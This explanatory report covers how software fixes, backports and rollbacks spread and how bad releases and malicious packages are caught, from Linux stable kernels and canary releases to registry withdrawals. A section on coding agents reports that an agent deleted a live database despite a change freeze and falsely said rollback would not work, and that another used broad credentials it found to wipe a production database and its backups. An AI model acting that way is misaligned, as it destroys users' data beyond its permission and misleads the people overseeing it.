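1. **Mainline.** A developer gets the fix merged there. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Everything you ever wanted to know about Linux -stable releases*, the stable series accept only changes that already exist in the mainline in the same or an equivalent form.
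2. **Selection.** The author can request a backport by adding a "Cc: stable" line. Otherwise the stable maintainers have to spot the fix themselves. It must be obviously correct, tested and no longer than 100 lines, including context. It must also solve a real problem, such as a crash or a security hole, or add a device ID. An answer can take a few days.
3. **Adaptation.** Someone copies the fix into each affected series and rewrites it where the older code differs.
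4. **Review.** The maintainers post a batch of fixes as a release candidate, and reviewers have 48 hours to object, according to the Linux kernel documentation. Security patches can skip this stage.
5. **Release.** Each series usually gets a new version every week or two.
6. **Distribution.** Ubuntu, Debian and others merge the new version into their own kernels, and users install the update.

The repair of Copy Fail, a vulnerability that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine, shows how far apart the series can be. The fault dated from 2017 and affected every series since version 4.14, according to the notice that Sam James forwarded to the oss-sec security mailing list. Menzel (2026), in *copy.fail and backport to LTS 6.12 and earlier*, traced the dates of the fix:

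| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the mainline release |
|---|---|---|
| 5 April | The fix appears in a mainline test version, 7.0-rc7 | 0 |
| 11 April | Versions 6.18.22 and 6.19.12 include it | 6 |
| 29 April | The vulnerability becomes public, with a working attack program | 24 |
| 30 April | Versions 6.12.85, 6.6.137, 6.1.170 and 5.15.204 include it | 25 |

Debian's stable release and several other distributions had no fix when the attack program appeared, at least partly because the fix was hard to adapt to older kernels. One participant in the oss-sec discussion said that it did not apply cleanly to them. The participant had tried to backport it but found that internal interfaces had changed, and chose a temporary workaround instead. For 18 days, anyone who studied the newer releases could have found the fix and worked out how to attack the older ones.

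### How long fixes take to reach distributions

The fix for Copy Fail was not unusually slow to reach older releases. Li and colleagues found that about 5% of the fixes in the three newest LTS series took more than 100 days to arrive from the mainline, compared with 15% to 25% in older series.

Many of the slow backports were probably oversights. About 30% of fixes entered the LTS series out of order, after fixes that had reached the mainline later. Half of these out-of-order fixes took more than 100 days, while every in-order fix took less than 80. Between 73% and 81% of the in-order fixes had a "Fixes:" or "Cc: stable" tag, compared with 26% to 40% of the out-of-order ones. A tag takes seconds to type once the author knows which commit introduced the bug, so better tagging looks like an easy way to shorten the delay, although these figures are only correlations. The out-of-order fixes were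 also more often large patches, which are harder to adapt.

Distributions add their own delays. Android's common kernel took in 78% of LTS fixes within a day, probably because one of its main maintainers also maintains the LTS series. Amazon took at most 25 days. At Oracle, about 20% of LTS fixes waited more than 100 days. Ubuntu 18.04 once went 144 days without taking in any batch of LTS fixes. Its maintainers said the company was busy with other work at the time.

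These delays run until a fix enters a distribution's repository, so they exclude the time users take to install it. Phone makers add another stage when they adapt Android's common kernel to their devices. Li and colleagues could not measure that stage because companies such as Samsung do not publish their development history.

### How a correct fix becomes a defect

Suppose the invoicing company also sells an older version of its program, which has the same fault in its due dates. The current version numbers months from 1 to 12. Its fix looks up the length of the month in which payment is due and moves "31 April" back to 30 April. The older version numbers months from 0 to 11, because it predates the company's change in numbering. An engineer copies the fix, but not the numbering change, into the older version, and the program builds.

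The copied code is correct in the newer version, which numbers months from 1, but the older version numbers them from 0. April is month 3 there, so the code treats it as March and still allows 31 days, which means the fix has no effect. January is month 0, which isn't in the table of month lengths, so from December the program crashes on every invoice due in January.

The renumbering is a missing prerequisite, a change that the fix relies on but the older release lacks. A missing follow-up can also cause a new defect, when an older release receives a fix without the later change that corrects it. Bai, She and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied 6,946 repaired kernel bugs that an automated fuzzing service had found, and at least 4.1% of the fixes repaired another fix in the sample. In one case, the first fix assumed that every network connection of a certain kind had a particular object attached,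 but some had none.

Backporting takes more work when a fix must go into several older series. Bai and colleagues describe a three-line fix that developers carried into seven series. They also found 2,329 fixes that had no explicit backport request but appeared in backport discussions, typically for four series each. Each series can lack different prerequisites, so a successful backport to one is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

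Tools can automate part of backporting. FixMorph, for example, correctly transferred 75% of 350 kernel patches to older versions. Bai and colleagues consider backporting easier to automate than writing a new fix, because the original patch already shows the correct result. But the original patch does not show everything it relies on.

### How often backports cause regressions

*Revisiting stable-kernel regressions* (Corbet, 2020) used "Fixes:" tags to count the stable changes that later needed repair within the same series. The count left out mistakes that developers corrected before the release, since no user could have encountered them. For the low estimate, Corbet assumed that fixes without a tag never repaired a regression. For the high estimate, he assumed that they did so as often as tagged fixes.

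| Version | Changes since the series began | Visible regressions | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4.18 | 2,423 | 45 | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| 4.19.102 | 11,758 | 412 | 3.5% | 7.3% |
| 4.14.170 | 15,527 | 732 | 4.7% | 10.9% |
| 4.9.213 | 15,647 | 722 | 4.6% | 11.5% |
| 4.4.213 | 14,210 | 602 | 4.2% | 11.8% |

A similar count in 2016 had found rates of only about 2%. Corbet suspected that the growing number of backports had raised the rate as well as the total. Sasha Levin, who maintains the stable series with Greg Kroah-Hartman, offered two other explanations: developers were getting better at finding bugs, or they were tagging their fixes more consistently. The share of mainline changes with a "Fixes:" tag had risen from 7.3% to 15% in a few years, which would make more regressions visible even if their true rate stayed the same.

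Censoring most affects the newest series, which looks best in the table. In 2016, Corbet knew of 20 visible regressions in the 4.4 series up to version 4.4.14. By 2020 he knew of 91 in the same 1,712 changes, which raised the low estimate from 1.2% to 5.3%.

There seems to be no later count of the same kind for whole series. More recent data come from Linaro, an engineering organisation for Arm-based systems, which tests release candidates. Linaro's *LKFT Test Stats* gives these yearly totals, from which the rates in the fourth column follow:

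| Year | Release candidates | Regressions | Regressions per 100 candidates | Cancelled candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 265 | 21 | 8 | 35 |
| 2021 | 564 | 83 | 15 | 51 |
| 2022 | 497 | 60 | 12 | 33 |
| 2023 | 444 | 110 | 25 | 54 |
| 2024 | 366 | 116 | 32 | 34 |
| 2025 | 292 | 83 | 28 | 41 |

These rates count regressions per batch, so they can't be compared with Corbet's, which count them per change. The increase since 2020 could mean that backports got worse, batches grew larger or the tests improved. It did not come simply from running more tests in recent years, since Linaro ran 341 million tests across all its kernels in 2023 and 151 million in 2025.

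Of the 251 candidates that were not cancelled in 2025, Linaro reported on 191 within 24 hours and on the other 60 within 48 hours. Its results therefore arrive within the official review period, but they cover only the hardware and functions it tests. Leemhuis says one reason for regressions is that the stable team lacks access to tests. In a comment on Corbet's article, a developer of the kernel's Windows file-sharing client said the client's team had automated tests but did not know whom to give them to.

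### Four releases to undo one change

On 16 February 2026, Kroah-Hartman published four stable kernels that stopped some machines from booting, and replaced all four the same day. The failures came from a change meant to fix a race condition that could make the kernel use memory it had already released. The change made the kernel lock a device before checking whether a driver suits it. Han (2026), who wrote the change, had run a 24-hour stress test and requested the backport. Three maintainers, including Kroah-Hartman, had reviewed the change.

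Some drivers register a second driver while starting up, when the kernel has already locked their device. With the new code, the kernel then waited forever for a lock it already held. Those drivers had to be fixed first. Danilo Krummrich, another reviewer, listed three such fixes, but the candidate for version 6.12.72 contained only one of them, and one of the other two had not even reached the mainline.

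The messages in Kroah-Hartman (2026), *6.12.72-rc1 review*, and the release announcements give the times for the 6.12 series:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 13 February, 13:48 | Kroah-Hartman posts 24 patches for review |
| Sunday 15 February, 13:46 | The review period ends |
| Monday 16 February, 09:39 | He releases version 6.12.72 |
| Monday, 14:27 | Mark Brown, a kernel developer, reports that an Arm test board does not boot |
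| Monday, 16:22 | Kroah-Hartman releases version 6.12.73 without the change |

The report came 4 hours and 48 minutes after the release, and the repaired version followed less than two hours later. Mark Brown had already found the faulty commit by bisection, which took six test runs. The *ChangeLog 6.6.126* (2026) shows that Kroah-Hartman committed the revert for the 6.6 series 74 minutes after the report. He explained there that the driver fixes had not all been properly backported yet. LWN's *Four stable kernels to fix problematic commit* (2026) lists the replacements as 6.19.2, 6.18.12, 6.12.73 and 6.6.126.

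By the usual measures this was an excellent response, but Mark Brown had reported the same hang on the same type of board on 20 January, 27 days before the faulty release, while testing fixes meant for the mainline. "Argh, I forgot about that 'issue'", Kroah-Hartman replied in February. People had detected the defect in one version of the kernel, but that information was not carried over to the others.

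The review period did not help much either. At least eight people reported successful tests, but apparently none of them used an affected machine. One was Nvidia's Jon Hunter, whose 28 test boots all passed. Mark Brown complained that a candidate posted on a Friday afternoon gets few useful results. His own report came about a day after Sunday's deadline.

In *Linux 6.12.72* (2026), Kroah-Hartman told all users of the series that they must upgrade. Less than seven hours later, in *Linux 6.12.73* (2026), he told those whose machines still worked that they did not need to. A distribution that waits a day before taking in a stable release would have avoided the fault. But waiting does not always keep faults out. Version 6.12.71, released the previous Thursday, fixed regressions from 6.12.69, which had already gone into Debian's stable updates, according to a reader's comment on LWN's *A single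 stable kernel for Thursday* (2026). Waiting would also have left users exposed to Copy Fail for longer.

The missing driver fixes were only part of the problem. In March, Krummrich's *Revert "driver core"* removed the change from the mainline too. He called it technically correct, but it meant that a driver that crashed while its device was locked could halt the whole machine, and drivers are typically the least tested code in the kernel. A developer later reported on the kernel mailing list that another board failed to boot with the change. Complete backports would therefore have prevented some of the February failures but left the stable series with a design that the mainline soon abandoned.

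### How AUTOSEL chooses backports

Levin said in a 2025 talk that the stable maintainers must consider about 100 mainline changes every day, of which perhaps five or ten are suitable for backporting. *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025) describes how Levin's tool AUTOSEL narrows the choice. AUTOSEL converts each change into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for similar changes in the kernel's history and what the maintainers decided about them. Several language models vote on whether to backport the new change. If enough of them agree, AUTOSEL refers the change to people, who decide.

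Levin then emails the proposal, with the tool's reasoning, to the developers concerned. The 2026 emails report the same series of checks each time. For *Fix gamma 2.2 colorop TFs* (2026), a correction to AMD's display code, AUTOSEL traced the faulty lines to a November 2025 change and classified the fault as new in version 6.19. It found no missing prerequisites, because the fix only changed existing constants.

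Each explanation appears under a warning that it "may be completely bogus". The warning is justified, because one proposal that Levin sent for version 6.17 included an explanation that began "Backport Status: NO".

On 20 April 2026, Levin proposed backporting a change in a network switch driver to version 7.0. The change tells the kernel not to forward certain packets because the switch has already forwarded them. The explanation began, "Now I have all the information needed for a complete analysis." Fifteen minutes later, Daniel Golle, who had written the change, objected that it made sense only together with another change, which made the switch forward those packets. Without that other change, presumably neither the kernel nor the switch would have forwarded them.

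Levin dropped the patch on 21 May, a month after the objection. The safeguard worked, but only because the author noticed one email in a thread of about 350 messages. An author who was on holiday or had left the project would not have replied.

Nobody seems to have published an error rate for AUTOSEL, and even a low rate per change could produce many bad proposals. Suppose that 8 of 100 changes deserve a backport, and that the tool selects 90% of those and 5% of the others. It would propose about 12 changes, nearly five of them wrongly. Reviewers would have to catch those five, and at the talk the kernel developer Tim Bird asked whether they might come to trust the models too much.

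Levin answered that language models can be wrong, but that people often are too. The February failure supports him, since a person had requested that backport. He also argues that people are sure to miss important fixes if they do all the selecting. Li and colleagues found evidence of this when they examined tagged fixes that Oracle and Ubuntu had taken directly from the mainline but that the LTS series lacked. Depending on the distribution's version, the LTS series also needed 21% to 35% of these fixes.

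A fair test would compare how often AUTOSEL's selections and the backports that authors requested caused regressions over several years. It would also have to count the defects that stayed in older kernels because nobody selected the fix. Corbet's 2020 figures don't separate the two groups, so they can't be used for this comparison.

### Urgent releases in 2026

The volume of fixes leaves little time to check each one. In December 2025, Kroah-Hartman (2025) posted 614 patches for version 6.18.2 in one batch. One person working nonstop through a 48-hour review would have less than five minutes per patch.

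Emergencies shorten the review further. When the Copy Fail backports appeared on 30 April, Kroah-Hartman said he would release them in about an hour. With a working attack program in circulation, another two days of testing would probably have done more harm than good. But this means the most urgent fixes, which distributions install fastest, get the least testing.

Several more serious vulnerabilities followed, including Dirty Frag and Fragnesia. In *Zack's Kernel News*, Zack Brown (2026) reports Artem Tashkinov's complaint that versions 7.0.4, 7.0.5 and 7.0.7 had come out within days to deal with incomplete fixes, regressions and new disclosures. Tashkinov thought this exhausted maintainers and distributions, and he proposed replacing numbered stable releases with a continuous stream of patches. That would save the work of preparing releases but would not allow more time to test the patches.

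The maintainers had already made mistakes under more ordinary conditions. In March, Levin had to replace a stable release that did not build for some users. He called it his own human error and said he did many steps manually because he had less automation than Kroah-Hartman. The LWN reader rolexhamster (2026) quoted this explanation in a comment, *no codified stable release process?*, and called the process amateurish. In the same discussion, aaronmdjones pointed out that the replacement was the second recent 6.6 release made solely to revert a faulty change, and asked for more testing.

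One volunteer tester replied that there were far too few testers and invited critics to join. Another reader thought the Linux Foundation could afford thousands of test machines. More machines would help only if they differed from those already in use. The February fault went undetected in tests on laptops, servers and Nvidia's boards, but one unusual Arm board exposed it.

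## How are bad changes rolled back in running systems, and what cannot be undone?

A company that runs software on its own servers can often reinstall an earlier version within minutes, without waiting for users to update. It can also limit the damage by giving each new version to a small share of users first. But reinstalling an earlier version restores only the program, so it does not bring back deleted data, recall an email or repair a machine that no longer starts.

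### Ways to limit and undo a release

In a staged release, a company sends a small part of its traffic to the new version, compares the results with the old version's, and then expands the release step by step. Engineers call the small trial a canary. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a faulty version that fails 20% of its requests. If it handles only 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail.

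Companies release changes in very different steps. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) describes how Amazon starts with one machine, continues with a small region and takes most of a week to reach every region. Vercel, a web hosting company, releases to 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users, with six hours at each stage.

A feature flag is a setting that turns part of a program on or off without a new release. With a flag for the new due-date function, the invoicing company could have switched back to the old function on 16 April, as soon as an engineer had identified the cause. Customers would have had correct dates five days sooner. But someone has to build the flag in beforehand. As paddo points out, adding one during an outage requires a new deployment, which the flag was meant to avoid.

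Some companies use a program that automatically reinstalls the old version if the new one fails its checks. Stripe, a payments company, deployed its payment services 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those deployments, while reliability stayed above 99.999%. At that level, a service can be completely down for only about five minutes a year, or an average of 0.3 seconds per rollback. Most of the rejected versions must therefore have done little or no damage before they were rolled back. Stripe has not said how many of the rollbacks were false alarms.

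A company can also keep two complete copies of its system. It installs the new version on the idle copy and redirects traffic there, so rolling back only requires redirecting traffic to the old copy. This method, called blue/green deployment, needs twice as many servers.

Restoring data requires a backup, because none of these methods can do it. Restoring a backup also erases every change made to the data since the backup was taken. If the invoicing company copies its database every night at 2:00 and someone deletes the database at 16:00, the shops lose 14 hours of invoices. Late detection can leave a company with no clean backup. If it keeps each copy for 30 days and a defect has been corrupting data unnoticed for 41 days, every copy it still has contains corrupted data.

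### Why a small trial can miss a small fault

Suppose a service handles a million requests an hour, and one in 1,000 normally fails. A new version causes one additional failure per 10,000 requests. To detect the difference, engineers need enough requests for the extra failures to stand out from chance variation.

Let b be the background error rate, f the additional failure rate and n the number of requests that the new version has handled. The background errors number about bn, with a standard deviation (the typical size of chance variation) of about √(bn). The fault adds fn failures. A common threshold for an alarm is three standard deviations, which the fault reaches on average when:

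fn = 3√(bn), so n = 9b/f²

With a background error rate b = 0.001 and an extra failure rate f = 0.0001, detection takes n = 900,000 requests. These contain about 900 background errors, with a standard deviation of 30, and 90 extra failures. A trial on 1% of the traffic handles 10,000 requests an hour, so it needs 90 hours to reach n, while a full release needs 0.9 hours. Both produce 90 extra failures before detection, because this number, 9b/f, does not depend on the share of traffic.

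The result is different for a severe fault. If a version fails one request in five, the evidence is overwhelming within seconds, and the delay comes from collecting measurements, raising the alarm and reinstalling the old version. Say that this takes ten minutes in either case:

| Requests the fault breaks | Traffic on the new version | Time until the alarm or rollback | Extra failures by then |
|---|---|---|---|
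| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 90 hours | 90 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 0.9 hours | 90 |
| 1 in 5 | 1% | 10 minutes | about 330 |
| 1 in 5 | 100% | 10 minutes | about 33,000 |

Google assumes in its simple model that detection and rollback take about as long with a canary as without one. That is reasonable for the severe fault, where the trial prevents 99% of the failures, but not for the small one. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* similarly says that a 1% sample is too small to detect subtle effects but large enough to reveal a fivefold increase in crashes. In the example above, a fivefold increase in errors would produce about eight errors in the first ten minutes of a 1% trial, instead of the usual two.

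Staging can help with small faults too, because the old and new versions run at the same time and engineers can compare their errors directly. After a full release, they can only compare today's errors with yesterday's. If the background error rate is 10% higher today, the increase adds as many errors as the fault does. The table's figure of 0.9 hours is based on a known, constant background rate, which few real services have.

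Gradual expansion also avoids the 90-hour wait. With Vercel's stages, the new version would handle 300,000 requests in the first six hours and 600,000 in the next six. A team that combined the data from both stages could expect to reach the threshold after 12 hours, with 10% of users on the new version. If it judged each stage separately, it would have to wait for the third, by which time the fault would have caused about 180 extra failures.

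Using more measurements also causes more false alarms. Google recommends no more than about a dozen. If each of 12 independent measurements triggers a rollback at three standard deviations, checking all 12 once will reject about 1.6% of harmless releases by chance, or nearly 100 in 6,000.

The frequency of releases limits how long a trial can last. Google strongly advises against running several canary trials at once, because their effects can mix. A service that tests 20 releases a day one at a time can give each at most 72 minutes. *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (Coelho, 2026) includes Anthropic's figures for merged changes, which rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to over 30,000 in September. Testing these one at a time would leave less than three seconds for each. Anthropic has many separate programs and can run trials in parallel, but a company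 at this scale must also combine changes in one release, which makes it harder to find the change that caused a problem.

Some faults pass a trial of any practical size. The defect behind the Microsoft 365 outage appeared only under unusually heavy load. The wrong due dates would have produced no errors, and the first one would not have appeared until three weeks into the trial. In April 2026, Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about Claude Code to three changes, including an instruction to be less verbose that made the code worse. Anthropic's own evaluations had shown no regression. The company promised gradual rollouts and longer trial periods, but as paddo notes, a six-hour trial with 5% of users won't catch a problem if the complaints arrive three weeks later.

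Waze, the navigation app company, once estimated that canary releases could prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*. Companies are relying on the method more as AI writes more of their code. CloudKitchens, which runs kitchens for delivery restaurants, uses canaries for over 80% of its service releases. In *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, Dauginis and Chen had not yet seen code quality fall there, and they credit careful human inspection. However, they expect companies to need protection like canaries if AI's share of the code keeps growing. Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled with AI, and the company has also changed its rollback capacity, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

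### How often releases fail and how long recovery takes

The usual industry measures come from DORA, a research programme that Google has run since 2018. Harvey (2026), in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*, gives the current definitions:

- **Change fail rate:** the percentage of deployments that cause failures in production, meaning the live system that customers use.
- **Failed deployment recovery time:** the time it takes to recover from such a deployment.
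- **Deployment rework rate:** the percentage of deployments that are unplanned work to fix bugs.

Until 2023, recovery time also included failures with outside causes, such as a power cut in a data centre, so older figures are not directly comparable.

DORA's latest figures are from 2025 because it cancelled its 2026 survey (Circei, 2026, *DORA Is Pausing the Survey*). *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) is based on responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What are the 2025 benchmarks for the key DORA metrics?*, only 8.5% of teams had a change fail rate of 2% or less, while 39.5% had a rate above 16%. About 21% of teams recovered in under an hour, roughly 63% took between an hour and a week, and 15% needed more than a week.

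These are respondents' own estimates, and a high change fail rate does not necessarily mean that users suffer, because the rate measures how often deployments fail, not how many users each failure affects. If all 1,100 of Stripe's rollbacks counted as failed deployments, its rate would be 18%, putting it in the worst group despite its reliability. A team that never checks its releases could report a much lower rate.

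The 2025 survey also found that people who used AI more reported higher throughput and more unstable releases, according to RedMonk's *DORA 2025* (2025). This is a correlation between survey answers, and agents have become far more common since. Newer data from CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for other companies, show that developers repaired broken main branches sooner in August 2026 than earlier in the year. The August data cover 22 million workflows and are summarised in Confident Commit's *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026). But a broken main branch usually affects developers rather than customers, so this is not evidence that live systems recover faster.

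### Effects that outlast a rollback

Even the program may be impossible to roll back once a new version has changed the database. Suppose an agent at the invoicing company moves due dates from a column called "due" to a new one called "payment_date", then deletes the old column. If the company reinstalls the previous version, the program will crash when it tries to read "due". Using a feature flag to switch back to the old code would fail for the same reason.

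The safer method is to add the new column first and have the program write to both the old and new columns. The company can then choose how long rollback stays possible, deleting the old column only when it is sure it will not need the earlier version again.

Other effects are outside the program's control altogether:

| Effect | Best available repair | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted or corrupted data | Restore a backup or rebuild the data from other records | Gaps since the last backup, and decisions based on wrong data |
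| Leaked passwords and keys | Cancel them and issue new ones | Anything an intruder copied or changed in the meantime |
| Leaked personal data | None | Copies in strangers' hands |
| Messages sent | Send a correction | Actions that recipients have already taken |
| Payments made | Request a refund or make a correcting payment | Fees, and money that the recipient has spent |
| Faulty mobile apps | Publish a new version | Phones whose owners do not update |
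| Machines that no longer start | Repair each machine, often by hand | Days of lost use |

Some of these repairs need their own software. If a fault charges 10,000 customers twice, the company needs a program that identifies the duplicates and refunds each one exactly once. Writing that program in a hurry during the incident could introduce more errors. Companies can also delay the irreversible step. If an invoicing program holds outgoing emails for an hour, a rollback within that hour can still keep incorrect invoices from reaching customers.

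### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024 it sent customers a small file with new rules for detecting attacks. One rule required the software to examine a 21st value, but the software had received only 20, so it read past the end of its data and crashed Windows. Because the software loads early when a machine starts, many machines crashed again at every restart.

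CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, about 8.5 million machines had crashed, and airlines, hospitals and banks could not work normally. Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it, but most of those that kept crashing could not stay on long enough to download the correction. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file, often one machine at a time, and encrypted disks also required a recovery key. Roughly 99% of the affected software was back online after about ten days.

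CrowdStrike tested new versions of its program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. Neither protection applied to the rule files, which went to everyone at once. Sending the files to 1% of machines first would probably have limited the damage to about 85,000 machines, because the fault was severe and immediately visible. CrowdStrike introduced staged releases for these files afterwards.

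Large outages since then have also begun with changes outside the ordinary code pipeline. paddo lists a database permission change at Cloudflare in November 2025, which produced an oversized file that crashed its servers, and a customer's valid settings change on Microsoft's Azure Front Door in October 2025. Azure released changes in stages and had a saved copy of its last good settings, but the outage still lasted eight and a half hours. In both cases, the change triggered an existing software defect.

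### Coding agents that destroyed live data

Coding agents with access to a live system can cause the same kind of lasting harm without releasing any code. In the best-known early case, in July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the agent of Replit, a platform for building and hosting software. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin discovered the loss during the experiment. The agent told him that a rollback would not work, but a rollback did restore the data.

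Hall (2026) notes in *AI code quality* that the application could still have been broken during the recovery. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones by default, so an agent working on a program can no longer reach that program's customer data.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, suffered a similar loss in April 2026. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single command to the cloud provider Railway, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The agent was supposed to be working in a test environment. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the mistake was possible because the agent had found credentials with broad permissions, Railway did not ask for confirmation,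 and the backups were on the same storage volume as the database.

The founder, Jeremy Crane, described the deletion publicly the next day, so detection took a day at most. Recovery took longer. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could restore the data, and PocketOS was running on an old backup with large gaps (Botcrawl). PocketOS began to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then restored the data, apparently in full. It told Live Science that it keeps disaster backups separate from those customers control (*'I violated every principle I was given'*).

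A Claude Code agent deleted a live database belonging to Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course provider DataTalks.Club, while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. Amazon's cloud service restored the database within 24 hours, after Grigorev paid for faster support. He then added backups in more places, daily tests that they can be restored, and settings that block deletion. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* points out that none of his precautions changed the agent itself.

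That was a sensible choice. In the two cloud cases, the data survived because the provider could still recover it after the customer's controls had failed. Better instructions might make a deletion less likely, but a copy the agent cannot reach also protects against mistakes by people. Three publicised cases cannot show how often agents destroy data or how often recovery fails. Some reported incidents are also disputed. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls for an interruption of its Cost Explorer service that press reports had linked to an AI tool.

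Railway has since extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware. This gives customers two days to reverse a deletion, which is ample when an entire database disappears and the application stops working. It would not help if an agent deleted a table that a customer uses only for its annual accounts, because the customer might not notice for months.

### What the coding tools' own checkpoints restore

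Many coding tools save checkpoints, which let a user return a project to an earlier point in the agent's work. According to the tools' documentation as of late 2025, checkpoints in different tools cover quite different things.

Claude Code saved a checkpoint at every user prompt and could restore the files, the conversation or both. The checkpoints tracked only changes made with Claude Code's own file-editing tools, so they could not restore a file the agent had deleted with a system command. Cursor's checkpoints covered the agent's edits to the code but not those a person made by hand. Both companies recommended Git for permanent history.

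Google's Gemini CLI took a snapshot of the whole project folder before its agent edited a file, though users had to turn this feature on. Replit's checkpoints could include the contents of a connected database as well as the files and the conversation.

These differences matter most when an agent does more than edit files. In the PocketOS case, the agent deleted the database, which was on Railway's servers. A local checkpoint could have restored only the code, which was not broken.

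## How quickly are bad packages caught and withdrawn from public registries?

When attackers put malicious code into a popular package, the registry usually removes it within a few hours, but malicious packages that few people install can stay online for years. Removal stops new downloads, but it does not clean machines that already have the package or protect passwords that have already been stolen. Developers who waited a few days before adopting new versions would have avoided most recent attacks on popular packages.

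A package is a ready-made component that programmers publish for others to use. A registry is a public collection of packages, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Detection latency for a malicious package is the time from its publication until someone first recognises it as malicious. It is measured the same way as for a defect, although malicious code is not a defect in the usual sense, since it does what its author intended.

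### How a new version reaches other projects

Suppose the invoicing company's program uses axios, a JavaScript package for exchanging data over the internet. The company's settings allow "^1.14.0", meaning any version from 1.14.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0. When version 1.14.1 appears, the next fresh install downloads it without anyone's approval. Axios also depends on other packages, so the company runs code it never chose. An attacker exploited this in March 2026. SafeDep's *axios Compromised* reports that the attacker only added a malicious package to axios's list of dependencies and didn't change axios's own source files.

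A lockfile prevents this by recording the exact version of every package, usually with a checksum, a short fingerprint of the package's contents. Everyone who installs from the lockfile gets the same code until someone updates the file. Many installs don't use a lockfile. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) estimates that 40–50% of installs of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models, fetched the newest version.

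Automatic updates can bring a new version into a project's lockfile quickly. GitHub's Dependabot looks for new versions and opens a pull request for each. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 finding that 56% of update schedules in Dependabot settings were daily and that other tools automatically merged about 8% of Dependabot's pull requests.

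Coding agents can install packages themselves during a task. Human review of the agent's pull request may then come too late, because malicious code often runs during installation. It did so in 94.4% of the malicious packages examined in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), which also reports 219 newly found malicious packages on PyPI. The code can steal any password or key the agent can access, even if the reviewer rejects the change. An agent may also get a package's name wrong and install one that an attacker has registered under the wrong name.

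### What withdrawal means on each registry

Publishers can withdraw a version, but the effect depends on the registry:

| Registry | What the publisher can do | Effect on projects that already use the version |
|---|---|---|
| npm | Delete a version within 72 hours if no other public package depends on it, or later under stricter conditions | New installs of the deleted version fail |
| PyPI | "Yank" a version, so that installers normally skip it | Projects that ask for exactly that version can still install it |
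| crates.io (for Rust) | Yank a version, so that new projects cannot select it | Existing lockfiles keep working |
| Go | "Retract" a version by publishing a newer one that lists it as withdrawn | The old version stays available, with a warning |

Registries limit deletion mainly to protect projects that depend on a package. In 2016 a developer deleted left-pad, a tiny npm package, and broke builds around the world. npm then restricted deletion. Yanking or retracting a release leaves its code available, so these measures suit an ordinary defect but are too weak for malware.

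Registry staff can delete malicious versions regardless of the limits on publishers, and PyPI can also quarantine a project, which blocks installs while staff investigate. Go authors do not upload packages to a central registry. Instead, Go's tools normally download code through a mirror run by Google, which keeps copies so that builds still work if the original disappears. An author who deletes the original may therefore leave the mirror's copy in place.

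### What remains after removal

Copies of a malicious package can remain available after the registry removes it. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* reports more than 4,500 malicious packages on the major mirrors of PyPI. A company's package cache can also keep supplying a version that the registry has deleted.

Going back to a clean version does not necessarily repair a machine either. The malicious axios versions downloaded other programs, which a return to version 1.14.0 would not remove. Endor Labs' *npm axios compromise* advises anyone who installed those versions of axios to treat the whole system as compromised and replace every credential.

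Attackers can also use credentials stolen in one attack to start the next. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces a campaign that began on 19 March 2026 with Trivy, a security scanner, and continued through npm and the security company Checkmarx. It reached LiteLLM on 24 March and Telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services, on 27 March. PyPI warns that attackers can use a stolen publishing token long after the theft, because it remains valid until someone cancels it. PyPI recommends short-lived tokens that a project's automated release process obtains for each use.

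An affected company finishes rolling back only when it has cleaned its machines and replaced its credentials, so the registry's removal time covers just the first part of the company's time to rollback.

### How long malicious packages stay online

An early study, *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020), examined 174 malicious packages from 2015 to 2019 and found that they had been available for an average of 209 days before someone publicly reported them. Many were obscure packages whose names imitated popular ones.

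Attackers who take over a popular package usually have much less time. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and none with a known removal time lasted more than 2.5 days. Twenty of the removal times are upper bounds, so the true median may be shorter. However, the sample contains only attacks that someone discovered and described publicly.

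The gap between 209 days and 3.1 hours does not show how much detection has improved, because the two studies covered different kinds of package. Well-known attacks on popular packages give a more detailed picture:

| Package | Date | Time to first alert | Time to removal | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ua-parser-js | October 2021 | – | About 4 hours | Nearly 8 million in a normal week |
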